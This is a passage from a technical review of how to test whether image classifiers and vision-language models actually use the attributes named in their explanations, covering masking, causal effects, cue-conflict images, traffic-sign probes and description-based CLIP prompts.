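Early masking is needed to interpret the low specificity found with late masking. A bird's head can predict its wing colour because the two colours go together in nature, however strictly the network separates the parts. That probably explains why specificity is low for birds even with early masking. In faces, by contrast, a hat is a poor predictor of a smile. The increase in specificity from late to early masking shows how much information had spread inside the network. For faces, specificity rose by a factor of four to fifteen. Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase for birds as roughly threefold,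 but across the networks they tested it ranged from 1.2 to 3.7 times and was usually closer to two.

This weakens evidence from location, because a model can select exactly the right patch for "black bill" and still use information about the whole bird. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) makes the related point that attribute labels in a bottleneck constrain the value of an output but not how the features behind it are organised. However, the probes show only that the bill's activations encode information about other parts, not that a particular attribute output uses it.

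Aniraj and colleagues also built a model that enforces the separation. It first divides the object into parts, then processes each part on its own. For chest X-rays, they checked whether the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area a radiologist had outlined. It did in 76% of cases, compared with 58% for a model with only the first stage. This is a lenient test, because touching the outlined area at a single point counts as an overlap.

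The same design might help with the stop sign. If the lettering and the outline were separate parts, an "octagon" output that received only the outline could not use the word, even though the labels never distinguish the two. This would work only if the shape of the cut-out did not reveal the letters. Nobody has reported such a test on the German signs.

Strict separation makes the model slower and less accurate. The two-stage model processes 143 images per second instead of 310. When it uses only the separated parts, its average precision falls from 72.0% to 63.5% on face attributes, but only from 34.7% to 34.2% on birds. Aniraj and colleagues recovered the loss by adding the outputs of the two stages, which raised precision to 73.9% for faces and 36.3% for birds. The first stage still uses information from the whole object, so the combined output no longer guarantees local reasoning, which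 was the reason for the separation. They nevertheless present it as a way to have both local reasoning and accuracy.

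## Whether the class decision depends on the attribute

Suppose that the "octagon" output of a sign network responds only to the sign's outline. The network's class output could still recognise stop signs by their lettering alone. The two outputs would agree on ordinary photographs anyway, because both receive the same image.

Testing whether the class decision depends on a stop sign's outline requires changing the outline and keeping everything else in the image the same. Another 10,000 photographs of ordinary stop signs would not test this, because the outline and the class would agree in all of them.

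### The causal effect of an attribute

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turn this idea into a number:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's score for a class on image I, and E is an average over images. "do(C = 1)" means the experimenter makes attribute C present, whatever the image would otherwise have shown, and "do(C = 0)" means the experimenter makes it absent. Statisticians call the same quantity the average treatment effect when C is a treatment such as a drug.

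Comparing images that have the attribute with images that lack it can give a very different answer from changing the attribute within an image. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network still ignored colour. Flipping a bar's colour didn't change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet colour had the maximum TCAV score of 1.0, which measures how often a small step along an attribute's direction raises the class score.

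Simply comparing average scores would also mislead here. If the two orientations are equally common, 90% of the green bars are vertical but only 10% of the red ones. A perfect classifier's score for "vertical" then averages 0.9 on green bars and 0.1 on red bars, a difference of 0.8 that comes entirely from the correlation between colour and orientation in the data.

The causal effect is an average, so opposite effects can cancel. If red raises the score on half the images and lowers it equally on the other half, the average is zero even if the network depends heavily on red. The differences for individual images are therefore worth reporting too. The definition also assumes that an attribute can change alone, but a sign that stops being red must become another colour. For such attributes, Goyal and colleagues compare two named values, such as red and blue. The result can depend on the replacement,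 because changing red to blue may affect the score even if changing red to orange does not.

### A stop sign repainted blue and a stop sign without its word

Three hypothetical networks all recognise ordinary stop signs. The first decides by the word STOP alone, the second accepts an octagon if it is red or has the word, and the third requires both the colour and the word. The table gives their scores for "stop sign" on four octagonal signs.

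| Sign | Word alone decides | Red or word suffices | Red and word required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, with "STOP" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Blue, with "STOP" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Red, blank | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blue, blank | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the score depends only on the word, repainting a real stop sign blue has no effect, and removing its word lowers the score by 0.96. If a high score requires both cues, either edit lowers the score by 0.96.

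If either cue is enough on its own, removing only one has no effect. Someone who tested the colour and the word separately would conclude that the network uses neither, although removing both lowers the score by 0.96. Similarly, people seem to recognise the benchmark's right-of-way sign by its diamond shape even when glare has washed out the yellow.

Averaging over all four signs reveals that the colour matters but not how. In the network that accepts either cue, red makes no difference when the word is there and a difference of 0.96 when it is missing, an average of 0.48. In the network that requires both, the two numbers swap places and the average is again 0.48. The interaction between the cues separates the two cases:

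f(red, word) − f(blue, word) − f(red, blank) + f(blue, blank)

This is 0 if the decision depends on the word alone, −0.96 if either cue is enough, and +0.96 if the network requires both. Computing it takes all four signs, and each additional attribute doubles the number of combinations.

Probabilities can also hide an effect when one class's raw score is far above the others. Suppose the raw score for "stop sign" is 12 and the only other class scores 1. If repainting the sign lowers the 12 to 9, the probability of "stop sign" falls only from 99.998% to 99.97%, even though the colour contributed three points to the raw score. A test should therefore record the raw scores as well as the probability and the predicted class.

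### What an image edit changes besides the attribute

Recolouring the sign in a photograph usually changes its brightness and its contrast with the white letters as well as its hue. Erasing the word leaves a blank red octagon, which no training image shows, so the score might fall because the image is unfamiliar. To help separate these explanations, an experimenter can make control edits, such as replacing "STOP" with other white letters of the same size or changing the red to a slightly different red. If the control edits lower the score as much as the original edits, the experiment has not established that the network depends on the word or on redness.

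Some edits are too complicated to make by hand. To test whether a "doctor" classifier depends on the attribute "male", for example, Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and position. They propose using an image generator that takes a list of random numbers and the desired attributes. Keeping the numbers fixed and switching one attribute produces a pair of images that should differ only in that attribute. But the generator learns from photographs and can pick up their correlations. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce this problem but probably not to remove it.

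Moayeri and colleagues used a cruder edit that needs no generator. They added random noise to one region of an image:

x̃ = clip(x + n · m)

Here n is the noise, m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and "clip" keeps the pixel values in the valid range. They compared accuracy with noise on the object, a_fg, and with noise on the background, a_bg:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where ā is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, which allows a fair comparison between models that tolerate noise well and models that don't. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33, and positive values mean that noise on the object does more damage. Surprisingly, ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks depended relatively more on the background than normally trained ones.

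Adding noise to a region of an image tests whether the classifier depends on that region, but several attributes can occupy the same region. On a speed-limit sign, noise along the rim corrupts both the red border and the round outline, so a drop in accuracy could be due to either.

### Shape against texture

Instead of removing a cue, researchers can set two cues against each other. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues published images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. If a network labels a cat-shaped image with elephant skin "elephant", it has followed the texture. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, recount, the collection has 1,280 images in 16 classes, and its summary score is

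shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s counts the answers that match the shape and n_t those that match the texture.

This score measures a network's preference for shape over texture. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how often the network recognised either one. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 0.8, the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at identifying textures.

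The usual procedure also restricts the answers to the 16 classes. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified on average 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when all ImageNet classes were allowed, and 20% and 30% with the restricted list. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 0.16 without the restriction and 0.40 with it, for the same networks and images.

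Many of the images are also poor tests because one cue makes the other hard to recognise. In one image, an elephant texture makes the outline of a keyboard unrecognisable. People shown the images agreed only moderately about the textures. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes.

Kim, Lee and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten that people recognise by shape, such as an hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as a strawberry. Kappa rose to 0.80 for textures and 0.98 for shapes. The new score ranks the correct class among all ImageNet classes and averages 1 divided by that rank, so second place counts 0.5. The average convolutional network put the correct class first for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. These figures show that either kind of cue can be enough for many classes,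 but not which one a network follows when an object has both, because the shapes and the textures belong to different classes.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly follow texture when an image's shape and texture conflict, while networks trained with guidance from language shift clearly towards shape. This suggests that the preference for texture depends on training. The experiment used a modified version of TinyImageNet, a collection of small images, so it doesn't establish how large current models behave.

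For signs, the equivalent would be a red octagon with "50" printed on it. This avoids using a blank sign, but it shows only which cue the network follows when the two conflict. A network that classifies the image as "speed limit 50" may still depend on the octagon when dirt makes the lettering illegible.

### German signs with recombined attributes

*Attack logics, not outputs* uses 7,227 recombined signs, some of them impossible in real traffic, to train and test probes for shape, colour and symbol on sign classifiers that are already trained. The signs would also be ideal for testing whether the class output depends on these attributes, but this step does not use the class output.

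The paper then connects the probes to the class output through logical rules. One rule is that a sign is a stop sign if and only if it is red and octagonal and has the word "STOP". Each probe gives a value between 0 and 1, and the value of an "and" is the lowest value among its parts, so 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.7 for "STOP" give 0.7. An attack searches for pixel changes that break a rule, for example by leaving the class at "stop sign" while the "octagon" probe no longer detects an octagon. The researchers retrained each classifier on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked images to see whether this made it more reliable.

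They also trained classifiers on biased signs. Each image had a 5-by-5-pixel rectangle pasted on its left side, in a colour unique to the sign's class, so a network could identify the class from the rectangle alone. The next table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if precision and recall are both high. The low class scores after biased training imply that the test signs had no rectangle. The last three columns show how well probes on the biased networks performed on the recombined signs.

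| Network | Class, normal training | Class, biased training | Colour probes | Shape probes | Symbol probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.522 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.170 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.421 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.296 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.689 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.132 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.444 |

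The biased vision transformer is the clearest case on German signs of a network that encodes attributes without using them properly. Probes recover colour and shape from it almost perfectly on signs that never occur in reality, so they cannot have inferred these attributes from the class. But the transformer's class score falls to 0.132 when the rectangle is missing. M3 was trained on the same biased images and its score did not fall, so a network need not depend on a cue that is available and perfectly reliable in training.

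The symbol probes did much worse, even on normally trained networks, where their average F1 ranged from 0.22 to 0.65. The classifiers must encode the numbers somehow, because they tell speed limits apart. They may have learned "50" only in combination with a round, red-edged sign, so that a probe cannot find it on a yellow triangle. But a lack of training data could explain the failure just as well, because some symbols appear on as few as 15 of the generated images, about nine of which would be used for training.

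Ordinary attacks change the class, rule-breaking attacks make the rules false, and rule-satisfying attacks, used as a control, make the rules hold more often.

| Network | Normal signs: ordinary | Rule-breaking | Rule-satisfying | Biased signs: ordinary | Rule-breaking | Rule-satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
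| ResNet-8 | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

The paper concludes that retraining on rule-breaking attacks corrects biased networks better than retraining on ordinary attacks. The advantage is at most 0.02, whereas retraining of any kind raised the biased transformer's score by about 0.8. The advantage is clearly larger than the variation between runs only for the transformer. The paper doesn't specify whether the ordinary half of the retraining images had the rectangle. If those images lacked it, they alone could account for most of the recovery. Ordinary retraining worked better against ordinary attacks for all five networks, though the difference was tiny for ResNet-8 and VGG-16.

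The results are strong evidence that a network can obey the rules without using the attributes in them. The biased transformer satisfied 86.9% of the rules, compared with 82.7% for the normally trained one. After rule-breaking retraining on normal signs, VGG-16 had the highest compliance of the five networks, 95.6%, although the "STOP" probe, which the researchers had left unchanged, now had an F1 score of 0.018. If a probe never detects "50", the attribute side of the "speed limit 50" rule is false on every image. The class side is also false whenever the network doesn't classify the sign as a 50, so the rule counts as satisfied on nearly all images. The paper warns that compliance does not establish causal use, so it doesn't treat compliance as a main result.

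At least one rule also looks wrong. As printed, it defines a sign as "no entry" if and only if the sign is round and white with a red border. Every speed limit sign fits that description, so a network that classified a 30 sign correctly and detected all its attributes would break the rule.

The paper reports no class outputs for the recombined signs. With them, readers could compare the "stop sign" scores for red and blue octagons, with and without the word, and fill in the four rows of the stop-sign table for a real network.

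### Removing the top attributes or keeping only them

If a network computes its class score from attribute values, experimenters can change those values directly and avoid the problems of editing images. Removing a value tests whether it is necessary for the decision, and removing all the others tests whether it is enough on its own. The tests complement each other when cues are redundant. In the imaginary network that accepts a red octagon or the word "STOP", removing one cue has no effect, but keeping either one is enough for the right answer.

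Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran both tests on a model that matches images with class names. The model gives each image a value Iⱼ for every attribute j, and gives each class name k a value Tₖⱼ. Negative values become zero, and the class score is proportional to

Σ top-5 (Iⱼ · Tₖⱼ) / (‖I‖ · ‖Tₖ‖)

so only the five largest contributions count. On ImageNet, with 4,751 attributes, the model classified 81.7% of images correctly. The table gives its accuracy after the researchers kept or removed the attributes with the largest contributions. For comparison, they did the same with random attributes that also contributed positively.

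| Number of attributes | Keep only the top ones | Keep only random ones | Remove the top ones | Remove random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

The model is nearly as accurate with only the top three attributes as with all of them, and it is usually wrong without those three. The same was true for birds, where accuracy was 76.46% with all attributes, 72.59% with only the top three and 7.58% without them. Random attributes are a demanding comparison, because typically only about ten attributes contribute to a prediction and a random choice often includes important ones. The last row of the "keep" test adds little, because the score never counts more than five attributes, so keeping the top five should preserve nearly all the answers by design.

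These tests show that the class depends on the listed values, but not that the values match their names. Shi and colleagues had the vision-language model GPT-4o compare each of 60 bird attributes with the images that scored highest on it. The attribute matched in 67% of cases, compared with 31% for random images, so the values only partly match their names.

A further test suggests the same conclusion. When Shi and colleagues replaced all the image's attribute values with yes-or-no labels, ImageNet accuracy fell to 49.41%. They attribute the drop to missing labels and the unfamiliar form of the input. Both explanations are plausible, but the result is also consistent with a model that relies on more than whether each attribute is present.

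Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, applied the removal test to a system that rewrites the scores of CLIP, the vision-language model, as a sum over 4,751 attributes. If sⱼ is the contribution of attribute j to the score f of a class, removing the n largest contributions gives

f′ = f − Σ sⱼ, summed over the top n attributes

| Attributes removed | Average drop in score | Predictions changed |
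|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| Random 10 | – | 1.4% |

Ozdemir and colleagues treat the growing drop in score as evidence that the attributes cause the prediction. But the score is a sum, so removing its largest terms must lower it, and removing more must lower it further, whatever the terms mean. The changed predictions are more informative, but ten attributes chosen at random from 4,751 will mostly contribute almost nothing, so 1.4% is an easy baseline to exceed. A stricter control would remove random attributes whose total contribution matches that of the top attributes.

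Removing the ten leading attributes left the prediction unchanged in 83% of cases. A user who reads a top-ten list as the reasons for an answer is therefore usually reading reasons that the answer doesn't need. The test also concerns the rewritten scores, which don't always give the same answer as CLIP itself. The two agreed on 92.9% of images in a 100-class version of ImageNet, but on only 72.4% with all 1,000 classes.

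### Why removing a direction disturbs other attributes

Removing an attribute from the activations of an ordinary network is harder, because the network has no separate value to delete. The usual method deletes everything that lies along the attribute's direction v, a vector of length 1:

a′ = a − (a · v) · v

Deleting one attribute's direction from the activations also changes the readings for other attributes, unless their directions are at right angles to it. In the attribute set of Ozdemir and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between two different directions is 0.75. Suppose "red" and "round" have directions with that similarity, and a blue sign has activations that lie exactly along "round". Deleting the "red" direction lowers the reading for "round" from 1 to 1 − 0.75², or 0.44. If the class score depends on roundness alone, it drops by more than half, and the experimenter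 would wrongly conclude that the network uses red.

Subtracting terms from a sum, as Ozdemir and colleagues did, avoids this side effect but can remove too little. Their explanation of the class "cardinal" lists both "a red head" and "a red crest on the head", so removing one term leaves much of the same information in the other.

Part of the difficulty is that one direction has to serve two purposes. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) therefore estimate two directions for each attribute. The reading direction detects the attribute while ignoring others, and the writing direction is the one along which the activations move when the attribute is present. For example, suppose the writing directions are (1, 0) for "red" and (0.75, 0.66) for "round". A red, round sign then has activations of (1.75, 0.66), and subtracting the writing direction for "red" leaves (0.75, 0.66),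 the writing direction for "round".

A reading direction for "red" must not pick up roundness, so it is (0.66, −0.75), at right angles to the writing direction for "round". Deleting this reading direction from the same activations leaves about (1.31, 1.16), which is 1.75 times the writing direction for "round". This removes the redness but increases the roundness by 75%. A probe gives only a reading direction, so even an accurate probe can be unsuitable for removing its attribute.

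### Transplanting attribute values between images

Vanian and colleagues used the writing directions to move attributes from one image to another. They studied a network that classifies faces as real or fake, and they split its activations X for each image into a neutral part B and a list u of 16 attribute values. In the neutral part, every attribute sits exactly at its detection threshold. With the writing directions in a matrix S, an image s that receives the attributes of another image t gets the activations

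X_new = B_s + Sᵀ · u_t

The network then finishes its computation from these mixed activations. If the 16 values determine the decision, the network should give the same answer as it gave for image t. It did so in 87.34% of cases.

That number needs a baseline because there are only two possible answers. With equally many real and fake faces, two random images get the same answer about half the time, and with four fakes for every real face, they do so 68% of the time. The 16 directions also cover much of what varies in that layer, where about 25 independent directions account for over 90% of the variation. Transplanting 16 random directions might therefore work nearly as well, but Vanian and colleagues don't report that control. They also corrected 99.8% of misclassified images by adding or removing attributes, but they chose the changes to flip the answer, so this is weak evidence about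 what caused the original mistakes.

An algorithm found the attributes without labels, and the researchers named them afterwards by looking at the faces that activated each one most and the parts of the face it covered. The experiment is stronger evidence that the network uses these 16 values than that any particular name is correct.

With labelled attributes, a transplant could test one attribute at a time:

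a_new = a_s + (u_t,j − u_s,j) · sⱼ

where sⱼ is the writing direction for attribute j. On a photograph of an 80 sign, an experimenter could transplant the values for the digits 5 and 8 from a 50 sign, and separately the value for the border colour from a blue sign. If only the digits changed the answer to "speed limit 50", the class would depend on the digit values, at least for that pair of signs. The directions would have to come from recombined signs, since real ones don't separate these attributes.

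## Attribute explanations written by vision-language models

An attribute output can include only the attributes that someone chose before training. Vision-language models don't have this limit, because they can relate an image to any phrase. Researchers use them for explanations in two ways. In the first, a language model writes a list of attributes for each class, and CLIP or a similar model scores them against the image. In the second, a single multimodal model receives the image and writes both the class and the reasons for it.

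### Attribute lists that contain the class name

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features help to distinguish a given class in a photo. The answers often cover colours, shapes, parts and counts. GPT-3 had no images in its training data, so the lists reflect what people have written about each class. Each attribute d then becomes part of a phrase such as "stop sign, which is red", and CLIP computes the similarity between the phrase and the image. The score of class c is the average over its list D(c):

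score(c) = (1 / |D(c)|) · Σ sim(image, "c, which has d")

The classifier picks the class with the highest score and gives that class's list of attributes as the explanation. The attributes are part of the computation, since every phrase counts towards the average. But every phrase also contains the class name, which can decide the result alone. The following similarities, for a photograph of a stop sign, are invented.

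| Class | Attribute | Similarity with the class name | Similarity of the attribute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | red | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Stop sign | octagonal | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Yield sign | red | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Yield sign | triangular | 0.23 | 0.19 |

With the class names included, "stop sign" scores 0.30 and the competing class scores 0.24. Without the names, the classes tie at 0.20. The explanation "red, octagonal" is true of the sign, but the higher score came from the words "stop sign".

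Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, ran this comparison on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a small version of CLIP. They also tried attributes they had selected using training images.

| Text given to CLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.3% |
| Class name with GPT-3's descriptions | 59.5% |
| GPT-3's descriptions only | 15.5% |
| Five attributes per class, selected from the same descriptions | 19.4% |
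| Five attributes per class, selected from a larger pool | 23.8% |
| Larger pool, no limit per class | 45.5% |

Removing the class name lowers accuracy by 44 percentage points. Accuracy is still above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the descriptions carry some information about the image, but far too little to account for the 59.5%. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) also reports a significant drop on six datasets of similar-looking classes.

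This test measures whether the descriptions are enough on their own. Separately, adding them to the class name improves accuracy by only about four points here, and some of that gain may come from the wording. On a second set of ImageNet photographs, writing "A photo of a" before the class name raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.3%, more than half of the gain from the descriptions.

### Random words and swapped descriptions

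Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) had already examined that gain in *Waffling around for Performance*. They kept the class name but replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words or characters, so a prompt might describe a waffle as "foot loud". Across eight datasets, CLIP classified an average of 57.3% of images correctly with the name alone, 58.56% with the descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. On two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions scored 0.2 and 0.6 points higher than the random text.

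Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. A single prompt may suit a class badly, so the average over thirty variations is more reliable, whatever the variations mean.

The descriptions do still affect CLIP's answers. When Roth and colleagues gave each class the description list of another class, average accuracy fell to 55.0%, lower than with class names alone. Real descriptions also changed more individual answers than random text did, correcting some and making others wrong. However, the harm from swapping descriptions was concentrated in satellite images, scenes and textures. On the CUB birds, accuracy was 52.5% with either the right or the swapped descriptions, so a user could have received another species' attributes as the explanation with no loss of accuracy.

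### Descriptions selected with the help of images

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, replied that descriptions do help if they are chosen well. Their method first uses the class names to shortlist a few candidate classes for an image, three in the main experiments. From a pool of descriptions without class names, it then picks those that fit one candidate's training images better than its rivals'. For example, "sailing through the air" separates an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" does not.

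When only the descriptions decided between the candidates, the method classified 50.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 11.7% for the language model's own lists and 0.08% for randomly assigned descriptions. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the random descriptions evidently had no shortlist. Their accuracy is about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give, whereas guessing among three candidates would be right a third of the time whenever the shortlist included the correct class.

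A fairer comparison gives every method the class name, with the best weight for it. In that comparison, selecting descriptions raised accuracy from 62.0% to 62.6% on ImageNet and from 51.8% to 53.8% on birds. Selecting from a random pool in the same way gave 52.3% on birds, so the meaning of the descriptions seems to matter there. On flowers, the random pool did almost as well as real descriptions (66.1% against 66.4%), and both were well above the 63.0% without selection.

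Gare and colleagues, whose selected attributes appear in the table above, argue that a list of attributes written from the class name describes a typical example of the class. GPT-3's attributes describe strawberries as red, but strawberries are colourless outlines in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. Using images to select attributes raised accuracy from 15.5% to 19.4% without adding any new phrases, which is good evidence that the attributes from GPT-3 were poorly matched to the classes.

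The 45.5% without a limit is harder to interpret. The paper describes one variant in which every class keeps the whole pool and each attribute has an equal vote. All classes would then get the same score, yet this variant reached 45.3%, so the lists must differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain. Large pools also raise the problem that Schmalwasser and colleagues found with random directions. Gare and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's similarities to 1,024 phrases, and it reached 71.1% with real attributes and 65.4% with random strings, so most of that accuracy doesn't require meaningful phrases.

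Gare and colleagues also collected pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as yellow aubergines and purple lemons. With only class names as prompts, CLIP's accuracy fell from 81.0% on ordinary pictures to 51.3% on these, and it tended towards "lemon" for a yellow aubergine. With selected attributes added, accuracy fell about as much, from 85.6% to 55.1%. Gare and colleagues attribute the fall to colour alone, but the new pictures include sketches and drawings, so style may explain some of it. Still, the mistakes suggest that CLIP's answer often depends on colour, even when the prompt is only a class name and no explanation mentions colour.

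*PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed the class name from the scoring. Its classifier detects the parts of a bird, compares each with a written description of that part, and chooses the species by how well they match. It classified 88.8% of CUB birds correctly after training, and users can define a new class by editing the text. However, Aniraj and colleagues showed that the activations for one part can carry information about the whole bird, so a good match with "black bill" may not depend on the bill.

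### Reasons written together with the class

A vision-language model generates text one token at a time, and each token can depend on the image and on all the text before it. The stated attributes can therefore affect the stated class only if the model writes them first. If it writes "speed limit 80" and then "because it is round, with an 8 and a 0", the reasons cannot have affected the class and may themselves depend on it. Even when the reasons come first, the class can still come directly from the image, as in M-CDIA, a traffic-sign network whose class output receives both attributes and image features.

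Supplying correct attributes doesn't necessarily help a vision-language model classify images. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) added written class descriptions to a model's prompt for German traffic signs, and accuracy did not improve meaningfully. The model may have ignored the descriptions or already had the information in them.

Mao, Teotia and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, measured how often a right class comes with a right reason. CLIP cannot write text, so they had it choose from sentences of the form "This is a photo of a volcano because there is a crater at the top". The sentences combined every class with every reason GPT-3 had listed. To get test images, they searched Google for each class together with each of its reasons. Twenty people each checked 200 of these images and, on average, found 86% of the labels correct.

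CLIP's answer was the five sentences closest to the image. Its prediction was the most frequent class among them, and its reason counted as correct if the image's labelled reason was among the five. These results are for the largest CLIP model in the comparison.

| Outcome | 10 everyday classes | 1,000 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Right class, right reason | 42.6% | 0.7% |
| Right class, wrong reason | 44.5% | 50.0% |
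| Wrong class, right reason | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Wrong class, wrong reason | 5.8% | 44.9% |

Each image has only one labelled reason, so some of the reasons counted as wrong may be true of the image, but this cannot explain a score of 0.7%. The totals suggest about six reasons per ImageNet class, so a program that took CLIP's predicted class and listed any five of that class's reasons would get both the class and the reason right on more than 40% of the images. CLIP instead selected reasons that belong to other classes. It matched one image of a castle with a reason describing a wading bird, and one image of an ice shelf with a reason describing rows of seats. Apparently, the class name brought the sentence close to the image, and the rest of the sentence had little effect.

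Mao and colleagues then trained a few additional inputs to CLIP on images paired with reasons. On the ten everyday classes, the share of images with both the right class and the right reason rose to 70.8%. On ImageNet's classes, where they used a smaller CLIP model, this share rose from 0.7% to 3.6%, but the share with the right class fell from 43% to 25%. Even a large improvement would not rule out that the model looks up the reason from the class it predicted.

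### The cost of asking for reasons

Current multimodal models name the class far more reliably. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether having to explain an answer affects it. They showed four models one or five example images for each of two to four classes, then a new image to classify. The images came from collections of everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. The models gave either the class alone or the class with one of four kinds of explanation: a short text, a list of visible features, if-then rules built from features, or statements in a formal logic.

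| Required output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| With a short text | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| With a feature list | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| With if-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| With formal logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

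The paper emphasises that average accuracy falls at every step, from 93.8% to 90.1%, but no individual model shows that pattern. Most of the fall occurs when Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest of the three models whose size is known, has to write formal logic. The other three lose less than one percentage point on average between the first row and the last, and Llama 4 Scout gains slightly. Writing a plain list of attributes lowers accuracy little or not at all. By comparison, providing five example images per class instead of one raised accuracy by seven points.

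Qwen's result shows that writing an explanation can change the class a model gives, but the difficulty of the format could cause this even if the attributes have no influence. A more direct test would change an attribute in the model's own text, for instance from "round" to "triangular", and let the model continue until it gives the class. None of the five conditions does this.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also saw models give the right flower species with the wrong number of visible petals. If the class had depended on the stated count, the error should at least sometimes have led to a different species. A single case of this kind proves little, because other features may have been enough to identify the flower. (They had another model rate the explanations, and those that named features separating the candidate classes more often accompanied a right answer.)

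### A model's own rule for calling something red

An attribute word also needs a criterion for when it applies. For ImageNet's annotators, a colour had to cover about a quarter of the object. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) prompted models to state their own criteria and checked whether the models' answers followed them.

The test images were black-and-white outline drawings of 220 objects and 25 geometric shapes, with between 0% and 100% of each coloured in small patches. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red apple, and some an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. The models had to name each object's colour and state what share of an object's pixels must have a colour for the object to count as that colour. A model that states a threshold of 50% follows its own rule if it answers "red" for an apple that is at least 50% red and "white"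 for one that is less red.

The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between how often each model named the colour and how often its own rule required it to. A model that always followed its rule would score 0.

| Model | Objects in their usual colour | Objects in an unusual colour | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
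| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

Every model followed its rule best on shapes, which have no typical colour. Nemitz and colleagues stress that GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong typical colour. This figure seems to describe the hardest images, where 20 to 50% of the object was coloured, because the models almost always followed their rules when the object was nearly white or fully coloured.

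Two further results suggest that an object's typical colour itself influenced the models' answers. When the drawing had no colour, every model except Claude Opus 4.6 still named a colour in 15 to 25% of cases, but never when the drawing showed a shape. When only 20% of an object was in its usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects, whereas people answered "white" about 70% of the time.

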